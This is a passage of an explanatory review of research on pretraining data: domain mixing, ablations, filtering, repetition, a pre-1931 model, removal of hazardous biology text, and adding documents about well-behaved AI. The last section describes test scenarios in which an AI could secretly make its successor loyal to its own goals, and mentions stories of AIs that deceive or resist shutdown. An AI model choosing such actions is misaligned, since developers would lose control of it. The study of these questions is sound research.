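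Doll and colleagues also found that larger models closed more of the gap to the next size of general model. They cite an earlier experiment by Malaquias Junior and colleagues on Portuguese legal, medical and accounting text. With the same amount of computation, specialised models beat general ones at every size from 1.5 to 14 billion weights. The advantage grew with size, which the experimenters had not expected.

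### Mixing a small specialised set into pretraining

These models all received their specialised text after general pretraining. DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) tests whether mixing the text in from the start works better. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the choice and timing of training text matter. However, its experiment controls for most of the confounders in the finance and medical comparisons.

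The researchers trained models with 1 billion weights on 200 billion tokens each. The control models saw only Dolma, a general corpus from the Allen Institute. For the others, 0.1% to 5% of the tokens came from one specialised set of about 300 million tokens of chemistry, music notation or mathematical proofs. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on that specialised set alone. They tried several learning rates (which set the size of each weight update) and repeated the set until the loss on unseen text from the same field stopped falling, so the control models' specialised training also continued until it stopped helping.

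A set this small has to appear many times to fill 5% of a long run:

passes = total tokens × share / size of set = 200 billion × 0.05 / 0.3 billion ≈ 33

At 2% the model makes about 13 passes, and at 0.1% it doesn't finish the first.

| Specialised set | Reduction in loss after fine-tuning | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40× | 23% |
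| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56× | 133% |
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75× | 81% |

A saving of 1.75× means a model with music in its pretraining needed about 114 billion tokens to match the control's result after 200 billion. For the last column, the researchers also trained a model with 3 billion weights on general text and fine-tuned it in the same way. A figure above 100% means the small model with early exposure beat the large one without it.

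The 133% for proofs is a percentage of a small gap. If the first and last columns describe the same runs, tripling the model's size cut the loss on proofs by only about 1.1%. On chemistry, the larger model cut the loss by about 3.5%, and early exposure made up a much smaller share of that reduction.

Reductions in loss of 1% or 2% are small, but in most settings they came with better results on other tests. At 200 billion tokens, early exposure raised accuracy by up to six percentage points on multiple-choice mathematics problems and up to four on music theory.

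Models already trained on specialised text also forgot less when fine-tuned. Before fine-tuning, they predicted general text about as well as the controls, which had been trained without specialised text. After fine-tuning on chemistry, the controls predicted general text worse than the models that had trained on chemistry earlier. DatologyAI attributes this to the controls' higher starting loss on the specialised text, which meant their weights had to change more.

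### Overfitting on small specialised sets

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Béthune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) names two problems with fine-tuning on a small dataset, forgetting and overfitting. A model that overfits keeps getting better at predicting its training documents while getting worse at new documents of the same kind. In DatologyAI's experiment, overfitting began after about five passes of fine-tuning. But a model that had already seen the music dataset 33 times in pretraining overfitted less during fine-tuning than a control that was seeing it for the first time.

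The researchers' explanation is that the surrounding general text prevents memorisation. At a 5% share, 19 of every 20 tokens come from general text. A change to the weights that helps only with one piece of music is therefore likely to make other predictions worse, and later updates will undo it. Fine-tuning doesn't include the general text that would reverse such changes.

The researchers tested a related remedy by mixing 10% or 20% general text into the fine-tuning stage. This slowed overfitting, but the control models still did worse than models with early exposure and no mixing. Either general text is only part of the explanation, or 20% is too little, since the pretraining data was at least 95% general text. The researchers leave the exact mechanism open.

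Early exposure can also go too far. They split the loss on unseen specialised text into the loss on the training documents and the gap between the two:

loss on unseen text = (A·T^(−a) + C) + G·T^b

T is the number of pretraining tokens so far. The other letters are constants fitted to the runs, and some of these constants depend on the specialised share. The part in brackets falls as the model learns, while the last term grows as it memorises. The total falls at first, but with enough repetition the last term grows faster than the bracketed part falls, and the total rises. This happens sooner when the specialised share is larger. For music, a 10% share worked best in runs under about 30 billion tokens, and 2% worked best beyond 240 billion.

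Very small sets reach that point almost at once. Even at a share of 0.1%, a run of 200 billion tokens makes about 67 passes over a set of 3 million tokens, and early exposure could then do more harm than good. For a set of 30 million tokens, it was better to add the set at 1% during only the last 20 billion tokens, which makes about seven passes. Even this schedule repeated a set of 3 million tokens too many times.

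### Rare subjects and early exposure

The benefit of adding specialised data early depends on how much of it the general corpus already contains. DatologyAI tested this with small models that learned to translate from English to Japanese. Adding translation pairs early lowered the final loss by about 2% when Japanese made up 10% of the ordinary pretraining text, and by about 5% when it made up 0.1%.

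This helps explain why it was hard for a specialised model to beat broad models in finance. In the web sample that Garg and colleagues classified, mathematics accounted for 1.35% of documents, semiconductors for 1.0% and mainframe computing for 0.4%. Hospital records are the clearest example of specialised text that is missing from the public web. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, pretrained models on 80 billion tokens of patient records from NYU Langone Health mixed with 627 billion tokens from the internet. They then tested the models on predictions that a hospital needs, such as whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days or an insurer will refuse a claim.

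Without fine-tuning, both general and specialised models did badly on four of the five tasks. After fine-tuning, the hospital model with 1 billion weights beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size. Its AUROC was 3.6% to 6.8% higher. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a patient who was readmitted, above a randomly chosen negative one. The hospital model also worked on records from another health system, so at least some of what it had learned applied beyond one hospital. Labelled examples were still essential, and pretraining on hospital records made them more effective.

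*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) compares how well two models classify descriptions of terrorist attacks. One is ConfliBERT, which was pretrained on texts about conflict, and the other is a newer general model fine-tuned for the task. ConfliBERT got 79.3% right and the general model 75.5%. They were nearly equal on bombings and kidnappings, and Meher attributes almost the whole gap to hijackings, barricade incidents and unarmed assaults. But these make up under 2% of incidents, so missing all of them would lower accuracy by less than two points, and the gap is 3.8 points. The general model may also have mislabelled common types of attack as rare ones, because Meher's training weighted a hijacking about 136 times as heavily as a bombing.

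The case for early mixing is less settled than the case for rare subjects. In its favour, Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, found that the longer a model trains on general text, the less it gains from each later increase in specialised text. They fitted this formula to runs that moved from web pages to code or mathematics:

loss = A·D₁^(−α₁)·D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

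D₁ is the number of general tokens and D₂ is the number of specialised tokens that follow. More general training gives specialised training a better starting point, but it also moves the exponent on D₂ closer to zero, so adding specialised text reduces the loss less. To illustrate with invented exponents, doubling the specialised text removes 6.7% of the loss above the floor E when the exponent is −0.10, and 3.4% when it is −0.05. The experiments used small models, so the formula may not hold for base models trained on trillions of tokens.

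*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a more limited reason to mix in specialised text early. Adding music to pretraining made almost no difference to the loss on music right after a thorough second stage of music training. When the total amount of music stayed fixed, moving some of it earlier increased that loss. The benefit appeared only after further fine-tuning on chemistry, when models with early exposure had retained more of what they learned about music. DatologyAI found an immediate improvement on music of only 2%, so the two results may differ less than they seem to. *Does your data spark joy?* reports that raising the share of specialised text at the end of pretraining can also help.

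Specialised text therefore helps most when general corpora contain little of it. Mixing it in during pretraining is most useful when the set is large enough to repeat safely and the model will be trained further afterwards, but it requires paying for a pretraining run. DatologyAI estimates that its 1-billion-weight model would become cheaper than a fine-tuned 3-billion one after processing about a trillion tokens for users. An organisation that expects much less use would spend less by fine-tuning an existing general model, even if it needed a larger one.

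## Experiments that change the mix of texts

DatologyAI could credit its gains to early exposure because its models differed in little else. Researchers use the same kind of experiment, called an ablation, to find out what each source in a general corpus contributes. They train one model on the whole corpus and others with a different source removed each time, keeping the network and training settings the same, and compare the results.

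Removing a source from the training data always changes something else. If the number of training tokens stays the same, other text has to replace it, so an experiment that removes code compares code with its replacement. If the number of tokens falls, the model gets less training as well as less code. The same source can therefore look useful in one kind of experiment and harmful in the other.

### Removing one source at a time

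In an early experiment of this kind, described in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) sorted the Pile's 22 sources into nine groups and trained nine models with 1.5 billion weights, leaving a different group out of each. They fine-tuned every model on the same questions and answers, then tested it on 27 question-answering datasets. The table gives the change in average score relative to a model trained on all nine groups.

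| Group removed | Share of the text | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −4.8 |
| Books | 6.9% | −2.7 |
| OpenWeb (selected web pages) | 6.9% | −1.4 |
| PubMed | 14.9% | −1.2 |
| Legal | 9.0% | −0.6 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.3 |
| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | −0.1 |
| Academic papers | 12.9% | +0.2 |
| Social | 1.2% | +0.4 |

The general web crawl mattered most, even for questions on academic subjects. Removing it lowered scores on those questions by 5.9, while removing the academic papers raised them by 2.2. Longpre and colleagues suggest that web pages and books cover so many subjects that plenty of academic material remains without the papers. Specialised text could still matter for its own subject, as removing PubMed lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8.

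Common Crawl was also the largest group, so removing it took away the most text. Relative to their size, books mattered about twice as much. The small effects in the table are hard to trust, because there was only one model per group. Removing social text, about 1% of the corpus, apparently lowered scores on web questions by 3.7 and raised them on questions about books by 2.6. This looks more like noise than an effect of the text. The tests could hardly have measured the value of code, since none of them required programming.

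A later experiment at Meta controlled for the size of the sources. Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *MobileLLM-R1*, used seven of them: FineWeb-Edu (web pages that a classifier rated as educational), StarCoder (code), OpenWebMath, Algebraic Stack, Wikipedia, arXiv papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They drew equally from every source and never repeated a document. Otherwise FineWeb-Edu, with 1.3 trillion tokens, would have swamped Wikipedia, with 3.7 billion. They also measured loss instead of test scores, using separate sets of text for code, mathematics and general knowledge:

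effect of a source = loss without the source − loss with all seven

Removing FineWeb-Edu increased the loss more than removing any other source on all three sets, including code and mathematics. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its breadth and call large-scale web text a "glue" between subjects. The specialised sources mostly helped in their own fields, but StarCoder also lowered the loss on mathematics. It helped mathematics more than OpenWebMath helped code, which is the reverse of what was commonly thought. Wikipedia added little to mathematics or code, but Zhao and colleagues still considered it necessary as a reliable source of facts.

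The test sets may have favoured FineWeb-Edu. Zhao and colleagues built them by sampling the training sources and several others, keeping the documents that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly, and having a language model pick the ones most relevant to reasoning. The knowledge set also included text from FineWeb-Edu. Results on the code and mathematics sets, which had no FineWeb-Edu text, are better evidence that broad web text helps with other subjects.

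The experiment was also short. If seven sources contribute equally and nothing repeats, Wikipedia runs out after about 26 billion tokens of training. Zhao and colleagues trained the final MobileLLM-R1 models on over 4 trillion tokens and chose the mixture by a different method, which estimates how much each training document affects the loss on the test sets. In the first 2 trillion tokens, FineWeb-Edu made up 64%, StarCoder 11% and Wikipedia 5%, or about 27 passes over Wikipedia. In the next 2 trillion, StarCoder fell to 0.5% and OpenWebMath rose to 23%, or about 37 passes over OpenWebMath. The ablation measured what each source adds on the first pass, and a 37th pass presumably adds much less.

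### What code does for other skills

StarCoder's effect on mathematics is relevant to an older disagreement about whether training on code makes a model better at other things. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) lists the usual reasons to expect that it does: code is logically consistent, builds large structures out of small parts, and is less ambiguous than ordinary language. The paper tests these ideas by altering the code that models learn from.

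*At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) compared two models with 2.6 billion weights each, one trained on ordinary language and the other on a mixture that included code. The model trained with code did better on most reasoning tasks, even though most of the tasks had nothing to do with programming. But the language-only model was an earlier release, so the two may have differed in other ways.

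*How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) compared two ways of adding code to the training data. The competitive design keeps the total amount of text fixed and replaces some of the language with code, while the additive design keeps all the language and adds code to it. If the starting point is 100 billion tokens of language, reaching a 20% share of code means replacing 20 billion of them in the competitive design or adding 25 billion tokens of code in the additive one. More code improved performance on some other tasks but could harm it on purely linguistic tasks and on tasks that needed factual knowledge.

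More recent results for mathematics contradict Meta's. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with code scored 14.38% lower on average across mathematical benchmarks than one trained on the same number of tokens without code. It also scored 2.11% lower on PIQA and 2.39% lower on HellaSwag, which test everyday common sense.

The two experiments measured different things, which might explain the conflict. Zhao and colleagues measured how well a model predicts mathematical text, and their set included documents from Algebraic Stack, which consists largely of mathematical software. A model trained on StarCoder should predict such documents better even if it is no better at solving problems. The 2026 experiment tested problem-solving directly. Its corpus also contained mathematics, so removing code under a fixed budget left more room for the mathematics.

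Training on code clearly improves a model's programming, but its effect on other skills depends on the task and on the text the code replaces. The 2023 claim that code improves reasoning in general now looks too broad.

### Choosing a mixture with a thousand small runs

An ablation can show that a source is worth including, but a developer also has to decide whether it should supply 5% of the tokens or 20%. The Marin team had to choose shares for 200 buckets of text (40 topics, each split into five quality bands). According to Held, they trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures of the buckets and scored them on benchmarks. They then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts benchmark scores from the shares. Evaluating the formula takes almost no compute, so the team can use it to search among untested mixtures.

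Suppose there are just two buckets, mathematics and web pages, and three small models trained on 10%, 30% and 60% mathematics score 33.5, 37.5 and 36.0. These numbers are invented. With m as the share of mathematics, the curve through the three points is

score = 30 + 40m − 50m²

The score rises at first because the model learns things from mathematics that it doesn't learn from the web pages, and later falls because it sees too few web pages. The curve peaks at m = 40 / (2 × 50) = 0.4. The team would choose 40% mathematics and expect a score of 38, although none of the three models was trained on that share.

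The squared term is needed here because with a straight line the best choice would always be all mathematics or none. In a real regression with 200 buckets, a formula with every squared share and every product of two shares has over 20,000 coefficients, far more than 1,000 runs can determine. Any regression on that many buckets has to make simplifying assumptions, for example that most pairs of buckets don't affect each other.

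The choice of benchmarks also shapes the mixture. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, found that they could predict which corpus would do best on a benchmark from word frequencies alone. Their measure is

UCE = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

where Q(w) is a word's share of the benchmark's text and P(w) is its share of the corpus. This is the average loss per word for a predictor that knows how common each word is in the corpus and ignores context. For models with 3.36 billion weights, it ranked three web corpora in the same order as their accuracy on all eight benchmarks compared. FineWeb-Edu led on science questions, while C4, an older corpus with a weaker reputation, led on PIQA and HellaSwag.

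Kim and colleagues then filtered a corpus to bring its word frequencies closer to those of seven benchmarks. Accuracy on the seven rose by about 14 percentage points for each bit the measure fell, but four other tests showed no such trend. Tuning a mixture to a set of benchmarks may therefore raise those scores without making the model much better in general. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025) found a related pattern in much smaller models in *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*. Further training on a specialised corpus helped more when the corpus shared more word sequences with the task.

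### Why small runs can pick the wrong mixture

Even with well-chosen benchmarks, the best mixture for a small run can be a poor one for a large run. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, traced much of this problem to scarce text, because a longer run with the same mixture repeats each small source more times. WikiText, a collection of good Wikipedia articles, has 117 million tokens. If it makes up 20% of the mixture, a run of 625 million tokens covers it about once, while a run of 10 billion covers it 17 times.

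Zhou and colleagues mixed WikiText with web pages and trained models with many shares of WikiText to find the best share. For a model with 1.17 billion weights, runs on a sixteenth of the final number of tokens overestimated the best share by 85 percentage points. When the researchers also cut WikiText to a sixteenth of its size, so that the short runs made as many passes over it as the long one, the error fell to 10 points.

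Without matching the repetition, Zhou and colleagues could also get within 9 points by extrapolating from runs of two different lengths, but the two lengths together took 19% of the final number of tokens instead of about 6%. For the smallest model, which had 30 million weights, matching increased the error of predictions from a single length from 25 points to 55. The best mixture here was the one with the lowest loss on WikiText, or on biomedical abstracts in a parallel experiment, so these shares don't apply to a general-purpose model.

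### Better text compared with better models

Developers have changed both their corpora and their models since GPT-2, which makes it hard to say how much each has contributed to progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the two contributions. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public corpus and a public training recipe (the network's design and the way it is trained). They trained models on combinations of the two, such as an old recipe with a new corpus. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, and the corpora from OpenWebText, a public counterpart of GPT-2's WebText with about 9 billion tokens, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and more carefully filtered.

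The largest runs used 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. At that budget, Patel and Han estimate that using the newest corpus instead of the oldest reduced the computation needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12.0, and that better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, since adding one effect for the corpus and one for the recipe explained 88% of the variance in scores.

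Patel and Han compared benchmark scores instead of loss, since models trained on different corpora can have different skills at the same loss. They averaged scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Because these scores are noisier than loss, Patel and Han repeated runs with different random choices. Similarity between corpus and test could also explain part of the gain, since models trained on FineWeb-Edu did so well on science questions in Kim and colleagues' comparison.

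The runs were also very small. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so 10¹⁹ operations can train a model with about 290 million weights on 5.8 billion tokens, at the commonly recommended 20 tokens per weight. Even OpenWebText contains more tokens than that. The factor of 12.0 is therefore probably due mainly to which text the newer corpora contain, rather than to their larger size.

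Patel and Han expect better data to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. They also warn that efficiency understates the value of newer recipes, because many of the changes made it possible to train larger models by keeping training stable or preventing it from running out of memory. Small runs don't face those problems. They did not study machine-written text, which AI companies now use widely.

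### Strict filtering or wide coverage

Some newer corpora are very selective. DCLM-Baseline keeps about 1% of Common Crawl, and FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that resemble teaching material. But strict filters leave less text, so long training runs have to repeat it. Developers therefore have to choose between a small set of good documents and a larger set with lower average quality.

Longpre and colleagues found early support for filtering. They rated web pages by their similarity to Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing the lowest-rated 9% raised the average score on questions by 2.5 points. Removing more than half still raised it by 0.7 points, but lowered the score on questions about books by 6.7 points. Removing the highest-rated pages instead lowered the average by 3.1 points.

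Repeating filtered text can also work better than adding weaker text. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found that, with some changes to the training settings, up to ten passes over a strictly filtered dataset could beat one pass over the ten-times-larger dataset it came from. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports a similar result for German, where models trained repeatedly on a strictly filtered set did better than models trained on new text from a random sample.

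Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, reached the opposite conclusion for developers with plenty of computation. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of various sizes for various lengths of time. For models with at least 330 million weights, the unfiltered sample eventually gave a lower loss than all five. Patel and Han cite this work when they warn against making dozens of passes over a strictly filtered corpus.

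The small sample made repetition unusually severe. The strictest filter left only 2.1% of it, or about 14 million tokens, so a run of 10 billion tokens passes over that text about 700 times. Mohri and colleagues also tried samples of up to 10 billion tokens, but compared unfiltered text with only one filter, RefinedWeb, which is less strict and keeps 13%. A model with a billion weights needed about one pass over the smallest unfiltered sample to beat one trained on the filtered version, and about ten passes over the largest.

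From these trends, Mohri and colleagues predict that training on the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens would beat training on RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ operations. This is a long extrapolation, to about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest existing pretraining runs. They expect filtering to remain important while computation is limited.

Mohri and colleagues' results are compatible with Fang and colleagues', because Fang and colleagues compared datasets at a given amount of computation, while Mohri and colleagues looked for the best model a dataset can produce, however much computation that takes. Current practice is closer to what Fang and colleagues tested. According to Held, recent open-weight models train on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, which would mean about four to ten passes over DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion.

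Poor text is more harmful to a small model because it takes up capacity the model needs for good text. Mohri and colleagues tested this by adding web documents with their words shuffled to the training data. These documents hurt a model with 15 million weights, but most amounts of them helped a model with 330 million weights when it was trained for long enough. Shuffled documents still contain some information, such as the fact that "France" and "Paris" tend to appear together.

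They also give a mathematical illustration, using a simple linear model that learns several unrelated tasks. Suppose the tasks together require ρ patterns and the model has room for r. Apart from random noise, the lowest possible error is

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + σ²ᵨ

where each σ measures the importance of one pattern, from the most important to the least. A model with too little room has to leave out the least important patterns, and some of those may be useful ones that poor text has crowded out. Once r reaches ρ, nothing is left out and the error disappears. The proof assumes that a model can tell the tasks apart perfectly from their inputs. False statements in otherwise normal text break this assumption, and Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if it reads so often enough. When they checked web pages related to exam questions in four subjects,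 pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by more than ten to one.

Larger models may also benefit less from repetition. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted the formula

loss = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

N is the number of weights, D the number of fresh tokens and D′ the number of repeated ones. E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The important quantity is η, the value of a repeated token as a fraction of a fresh one, which falls as repetition continues. At 20 fresh tokens per weight, the fit implies that unlimited repetition helps at most as much as about four extra corpora of fresh text for a model with 600 million weights, and about 1.5 for one with 7 billion. The second figure is an extrapolation, since the largest model trained had 600 million weights. *Repetition over Diversity* suggests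 instead that larger models may keep benefiting from repetition for longer, so the effect of model size is still uncertain.

Developers can also keep weaker text and label it. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), every training document began with a marker for its quality. Beyond about 10²¹ operations, training on only the top quality tier made results worse, while including lower tiers kept improving them. The model did best when prompted with the marker for medium-high quality.

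## Corpora with something left out, added or replaced

Because the sources in a corpus overlap, some researchers have made more drastic changes to find out what a model learns from its text. They have removed a whole period or subject from every source, added millions of documents on one theme, or started training on meaningless sequences of symbols.

### No text after 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose this cutoff because American works from 1930 and earlier are out of copyright. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists similar but smaller models, including Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion weights and a 1913 cutoff.

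Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design and amount of computation, on FineWeb, a corpus of web pages. The two models scored similarly on tests of language understanding and working with numbers, but talkie did clearly worse on knowledge. Removing the questions that made no sense from the viewpoint of 1930 roughly halved that gap.

Unfamiliar wording can also lower a historical model's score. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports benchmark results for several such models before and after a language model rewrote the questions to fit a setting before 1800. The rewriting raised the scores of the historical models and lowered those of modern ones. Talkie's gain (51.2 to 52.3) was too small to be significant, so wording probably explains little of its deficit.

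Levine and colleagues also measured how well talkie predicted descriptions of historical events. They calculated its loss, in bits per byte, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and averaged the results by decade. The average loss rose for events after 1930, most noticeably in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

This is weak evidence about forecasting. A sentence about a television broadcast or a NATO summit takes more bits to encode partly because the words are new to the model, whether or not it could have predicted the event. The levelling off fits this explanation, because once most names and institutions are unfamiliar, another twenty years may not make the text much harder to predict. Levine and colleagues call the test an early attempt and plan better ones.

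The coding test is more informative, because almost nothing written before 1931 resembles a computer program. Levine and colleagues trained pairs of models of several sizes, one on old text and one on web text, and gave them problems from HumanEval, a Python programming test. The prompt included a few working Python functions as examples. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was right.

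The models trained on old text did far worse than those trained on web text, which included code, but they improved slowly with scale. All their correct programs were either single lines, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to an example. One prompt contained a function that shifts every letter five places along the alphabet, and the task was to write a function that reverses the shift. The model copied the first function and changed a plus sign to a minus.

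Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But 100 attempts leave a lot to luck. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

If p is only 1%, this is 63%. A model that usually copies the example unchanged and occasionally swaps a sign would therefore get credit for this problem more often than not. So the test shows that a model trained on old newspapers and patents can pick up a notation from a few examples and copy it with small changes, which is a real skill but not yet programming.

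### Leaks and bad scans

Some later text got into talkie's corpus anyway, because library catalogues contain wrong dates and old books come with modern introductions and footnotes. Levine and colleagues built a filter to detect anachronistic word sequences, but an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion weights had still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The version with 13 billion weights had also learned some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

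Talking to the model doesn't reliably reveal such leaks. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie, when asked about a second world war, replied that none was coming because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", even though its training data included some text about World War II. The chat version has another source of modern influence, because Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude models to judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it.

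How much the leaks matter depends on the claim. Some researchers want to know whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity by itself, and a single leaked document could spoil that experiment. Leaks can't explain talkie's failures, since extra modern text would only have helped. They probably don't explain its good scores on language understanding either, because a few stray footnotes would hardly affect those.

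Poor text recognition has the opposite effect. People or machines had to transcribe every document in the corpus from paper, and one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* turned "Emerald City" into "Emerald Cit4". In controlled experiments, models trained on the output of conventional scanning software learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Part of talkie's deficit against its twin may therefore come from transcription errors and not from what people knew in 1930. Newer scanning software makes fewer errors, but Levine and colleagues found that it tends to insert modern facts.

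A cutoff also doesn't guarantee that a model represents its own period well. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found talkie only modestly good at writing in the style of a given decade. Talkie's writing tends to sound too modern for the nineteenth century, probably because its corpus contains more text from the later decades.

### Hazardous biology removed

A cutoff date removes everything people learned or invented afterwards, so it is hard to trace a particular gap in a model's knowledge to particular missing documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed only one subject, biology that might help someone build a weapon. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without this material.

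A language model first drew up a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of those terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main corpus. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents near the end of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text twice, so that every model got the same number of training tokens.

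O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about facts that are related to making weapons but harmless in themselves, and did not test whether a model could help to make a weapon. Always choosing the longest answer got 46% of the original questions right, compared with 25% for guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance.

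After the filtering, scores on common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology stayed about the same, even though the filter had also removed a good deal of harmless scientific text.

The gap was also hard to close. Developers more often try to suppress dangerous knowledge during post-training, but a few hundred steps of fine-tuning usually bring it back. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject. The models substantially resisted relearning it for the full 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards.

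Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which had not been chosen to teach the suppressed subject, quickly undid a post-training safeguard but did not improve the filtered models' scores. The safeguard had apparently left the knowledge in the weights and only blocked its use, while the filtered models had never learned it. The gap is not necessarily permanent, because the 305 million tokens were about one part in 1,800 of the original training, and a determined developer could use more.

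The filtered models could still use such facts when someone supplied them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and put the abstract of a paper containing the answer into each prompt. The filtered models did well, so they could still understand a biology abstract even though they lacked the facts in it. However, the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the results show reading comprehension but are little evidence of expert reasoning. None of the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

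O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had a language model write false versions of the documents on the hazardous subject, and mixed these into the end of pretraining. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the real questions. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better. They also think that rewriting documents one at a time never produced a coherent set of false beliefs.

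### Documents about well-behaved AI added

Machine-written documents had a much larger effect in a later experiment on how models expect an AI to behave. The web is full of stories and essays about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. A model that has read them and then gets the prompt "You are an AI assistant" might predict that such an assistant will behave badly, and act accordingly. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this idea, which they call self-fulfilling misalignment. (An aligned system acts as its developers and users intend, and a misaligned one doesn't.)

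Researchers compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights. One was trained on an ordinary corpus, and another on a corpus filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on the ordinary corpus plus about 1% of machine-written documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and chose well, for one model, or badly, for the other. These documents imitated research papers, news reports, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries.

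To test the models, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on writing about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers generated matching documents, on average about 2,800 for each side. They held out the other 1,503 questions and generated no documents for them. The table gives the share of misaligned choices by the base models.

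| Corpus | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% is partly due to the model having read thousands of documents about situations like the one in each question, in all of which the AI chose the aligned action. The held-out questions are a better test, and the fall was just as steep on them. But Claude wrote those questions too, in the same format and from the same kind of literature, so a model could do well on both sets just by learning that an AI in a story like this picks the virtuous option.

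The documents about misaligned AI matched the others in number and kind but differed in what the AI chose, so simply training on more machine-written text about AI can't account for the improvement. They did little harm, raising the misaligned share by six points on the matched questions and not at all on the held-out ones. The evidence that good examples help is therefore much stronger than the evidence that bad examples hurt, although the improvement from removing discussion of AI suggests that ordinary web text has some bad influence.

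Post-training weakened the effect but did not remove it. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, then tested them with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with the ordinary corpus chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model with documents about aligned AI chose it 9% of the time, a difference of 25 points, down from 36 before post-training. The model that had read about misaligned AI also did better than the one with the ordinary corpus. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if a model has seen plenty of it, which is in tension with the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

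The documents still helped when they were added only at the very end of base training. Adding 500 million tokens of them at that point gave a misaligned share of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the model read about ten times as many throughout. A developer could therefore apply the method to an existing base model. Adding documents throughout training also lowered the average score on seven ordinary benchmarks from 49% to 45%, and the score on PIQA, where guessing gets 50%, from 66% to 55%.

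A two-option questionnaire measures what a model predicts an AI assistant would choose, not what the model would do over a long task with tools and real opportunities to misbehave. Tice and colleagues say their models were too weak for such a test. The options also make the good answer fairly obvious. The experiment had one training run per corpus, and post-training did not include the reinforcement learning that large developers now use. Still, it shows that about 1% of the text can change the persona, or character, that a base model adopts when told it is an AI.

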